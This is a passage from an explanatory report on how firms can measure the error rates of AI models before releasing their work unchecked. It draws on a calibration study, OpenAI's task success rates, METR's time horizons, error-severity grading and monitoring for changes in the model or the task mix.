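| After five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| After three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| After one perfect score within ten attempts (the rule the procedure nearly always chose) | 25.0% | 1.2% |

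Accepting an answer because a checker gave it 0.95 five times in a row breaks the error limit, though a manager would probably trust such an answer. The 1.2% error rate is imprecise because it comes from 3 wrong answers among 250. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still within the limit.

In the paper's main result, the average share of questions automated over 30 repetitions rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts graded more answers, from 1,000 up to 5,000. With 1,000 graded answers, the procedure approved the perfect-score rule in 3 repetitions and sent everything to people in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29. The average therefore rose because the rule was approved more often, not because automation gradually expanded. The workflow was equally good throughout, and the extra grading only made the firm more likely to be able to prove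 it.

On 1,676 of the hardest questions, the procedure approved nothing at a 5% limit, even with 800 graded answers. The perfect-score rule was probably safe, since its error rate was about 1.5% on the questions set aside for calibration. But few answers to hard questions get a perfect score, and most of the 800 graded answers passed only at lower thresholds. When Cho and Sun raised the limit to 10%, the procedure approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions.

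A firm needs to grade many more answers to show that a model meets its error limit when the model's true error rate is close to that limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, the firm needed about 600 graded answers when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun also prove that no method of choosing which answers to grade can avoid this steep increase.

A firm can weigh the time spent grading against the work it saves. If grading an answer takes an expert 5 minutes, 5,000 answers take about 417 hours. If answering a question by hand takes 15 minutes, releasing a quarter of the answers saves an average of 3.75 minutes per question, so the firm recovers the grading time after about 6,700 questions. Grading would therefore be worthwhile only for tasks that come up very often, such as the 100,000 repair invoices a year that the logistics company received, and not for most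 advisory work.

Cho and Sun graded the answers in the study with the benchmark's answer key and grading software, corrected the software's mistakes with the help of an AI coding tool, and examined the ambiguous cases themselves. No firm's own experts graded the answers, so the procedure has yet to be tested with busy professionals as graders.

### Very different rates in one organisation

A firm has to measure each kind of task separately, because the rates can be far apart even when the staff and the tools are the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’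 Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the rates by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If OpenAI set a single rule for coding agents based on their average error rate, it would trust them too much with serving code and too little with monitoring. A manager elsewhere might well have covered both with one rule, since both are technical work.

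Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as a 75% failure rate. That is fair, but a failure here means that the agent did not finish the task alone, not that three-quarters of the serving code reached users with faults.

Firms also can't sort the tasks by success rate without knowing how much harm an error does and how likely they are to catch it. Serving code that doesn't work will often fail a test, and an engineer can then fix it. If an agent overlooks a fault in a training run, nobody gets an alert, just as when the run is going well. The 21% of monitoring tasks that fail may therefore do more harm than the 75% of coding tasks that fail.

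### Longer tasks and higher standards

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, measures how models' reliability falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

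According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers start by timing skilled people on the tasks, which mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run each AI agent six times on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people took. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

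In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus cut the longest suitable task to about a fourteenth of its length. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

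By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported in November that models were getting harder to measure as they improved.

The same kind of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for October, with each band of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. With only two points, the result is rough:

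| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, February 2026 | OpenAI's agents on its research tasks, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | about 2 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | about 16 minutes |
| 95% (extrapolated) | about 3 minutes | about 1.5 minutes |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) points to the same gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons forecast from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for September imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes in the table.

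Naam's comparison relies on converting scores from a different benchmark index into METR's horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every task length. But a large gap is to be expected, because METR chooses self-contained tasks that software can score. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. A firm's own tasks probably resemble OpenAI's more than METR's.

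Cutting work into pieces of a few minutes may not make a model reliable, though the last row could be read that way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI. A ten-minute task is therefore not much safer than a half-hour one, and METR's curve can't be trusted for tasks this short. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

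When a model succeeds on 50% of attempts overall, its success rate also usually varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can find out what the tasks in the reliable third have in common can delegate those and keep the others, which is far better than avoiding all tasks of that length.

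### Grading how bad the errors are

An error rate counts a clumsy sentence and a false profit figure the same way if both fail the standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reports trying six models on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. That is a useful warning to anyone who sorts tasks by benchmark scores. But a firm also needs to know whether work failed because it was dull or because it was dangerously wrong.

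Graders can record the severity of each error as well as its presence. Suppose that a firm grades 500 summaries of contracts and finds 40 faulty ones:

| Severity | Errors found | Cost of each | Average loss per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong heading | 30 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Moderate, such as a missing notice period | 9 | 500 | 9 |
| Serious, such as a missed guarantee | 1 | 100,000 | 200 |

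The serious error, one of 40, accounts for 95% of the expected loss. Without it in the sample, the firm would have estimated a loss of about 10 per summary instead of 210 and might have stopped checking. With one serious error in 500, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%, which would put the average loss between about 15 and about 1,120.

A firm should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity. It can allow minor faults in 10% of summaries and still require someone to read every summary before release until it knows that serious errors are rarer than one in a thousand. Grading 500 summaries is more than enough to confirm the first limit. Checking only for serious errors can also be quicker than a full grading, because a lawyer who checks just the guarantees, the sums and the parties can get through many more summaries in a day.

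### When the sorting expires

The guarantee in Cho and Sun's procedure holds only while the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks stay the same as during grading. It no longer applies if a supplier changes the model, a colleague rewrites the prompt, or clients bring different work.

A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest to overlook because the software stays the same. In Cho and Sun's data, the hardest questions made up about a fifth of the total. After ten rounds, the model was wrong on about 22% of them and about 9% of the others. If the hard questions grew to half of the work, the overall error rate would rise from about 11% to about 15%. A law firm's error rate could rise in the same way if it won a client with unusually old contracts.

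A firm can notice such changes in three ways, which differ in cost. The first is to track the share of outputs that pass the verifier, which requires no grading. A sudden jump or fall in that share means the model or the work has changed. But the share can also hold steady while more of the passed answers are wrong.

The firm can also keep a few hundred tasks with known answers and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes. It should compare the results task by task. If the old version got 12 of 300 wrong and the new one gets 8 wrong, the new one may have fixed 10 errors and introduced 6 others, which could be in places reviewers have learned not to look. The test set also loses its value if staff keep adjusting the prompt until it passes the test.

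A firm can only tell how a model is doing on current tasks by continuing to grade a random sample of released work. For example, if the error rate is 1% and a firm grades 50 outputs a week, it expects about 2 errors in four weeks, and might decide to investigate if it finds 5 or more. Under that rule, it has about a 72% chance of noticing within four weeks if the rate triples to 3%, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. If it graded 10 outputs a week, it would need 20 weeks to have the same chances, and the supplier might have replaced the model again by then.

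OpenAI's models doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so an old sorting can also be too cautious. When a new version arrives, the firm can run it alongside the old one and have experts grade its outputs before anyone uses them. The trial should include tasks that the firm had reserved for people, because the new version may be able to do them. Until experts have graded enough of its outputs, people should go back to checking the tasks that the old version did alone.

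### Rare disasters and disputed errors

Measurement helps least with tasks where errors do the most harm. A bank that issues 40 prospectuses a year would need 75 years to collect 3,000, and it would change models many times in that period. A firm can't show from its own records that such work is safe to leave unread, so the sensible default is to keep checking it, however good the model seems.

Testing the model on difficult cases helps if the firm knows which kinds of cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose that 5% of supplier contracts have the termination clause in a schedule at the back. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 of them. The firm can instead pick out 100 such contracts and count the model's errors. If the model misses the clause in 40 of them, this cause alone produces errors in about 2% of all supplier contracts. This method can't find a weakness that nobody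 has thought of. Firms could find more of those by pooling their graded outputs, but they would have to agree on a grading standard and protect their clients' documents.

The sample size calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Three hundred summaries of one landlord's standard lease are closer to a single test than to 300, because the model is likely to repeat any misreading. A firm should spread its sample over as many clients and document types as it can.

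Finally, experts don't always agree on which answers are wrong. Cho and Sun dropped 377 of 8,872 questions, about 4%, because they could not reliably determine the right answer from the source. The questions were about figures in published reports, where one would expect little room for dispute. The share is surely higher for legal advice or strategy, and a firm can't drop the client tasks that are hard to judge.

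Disagreement among graders limits how low an error rate a firm can confirm. If graders wrongly mark 2% of correct outputs as faulty, a perfect model will appear to have a 2% error rate and fail to meet a 1% limit. The chance that they mark no errors in 300 of its outputs is only about 0.2%. Having a second expert check each suspected error removes most of these false marks.

A second expert helps less when the dispute is about judgement. One partner may think a memo must mention a remote tax risk, and another that mentioning it would only confuse the client. The measured error rate then depends on who grades the memo. The firm can settle some of these disputes by writing down in advance which omissions count as errors. If its experts still can't agree on a large share of the outputs, it has no error rate to sort by, and a person has to take responsibility for each judgement.
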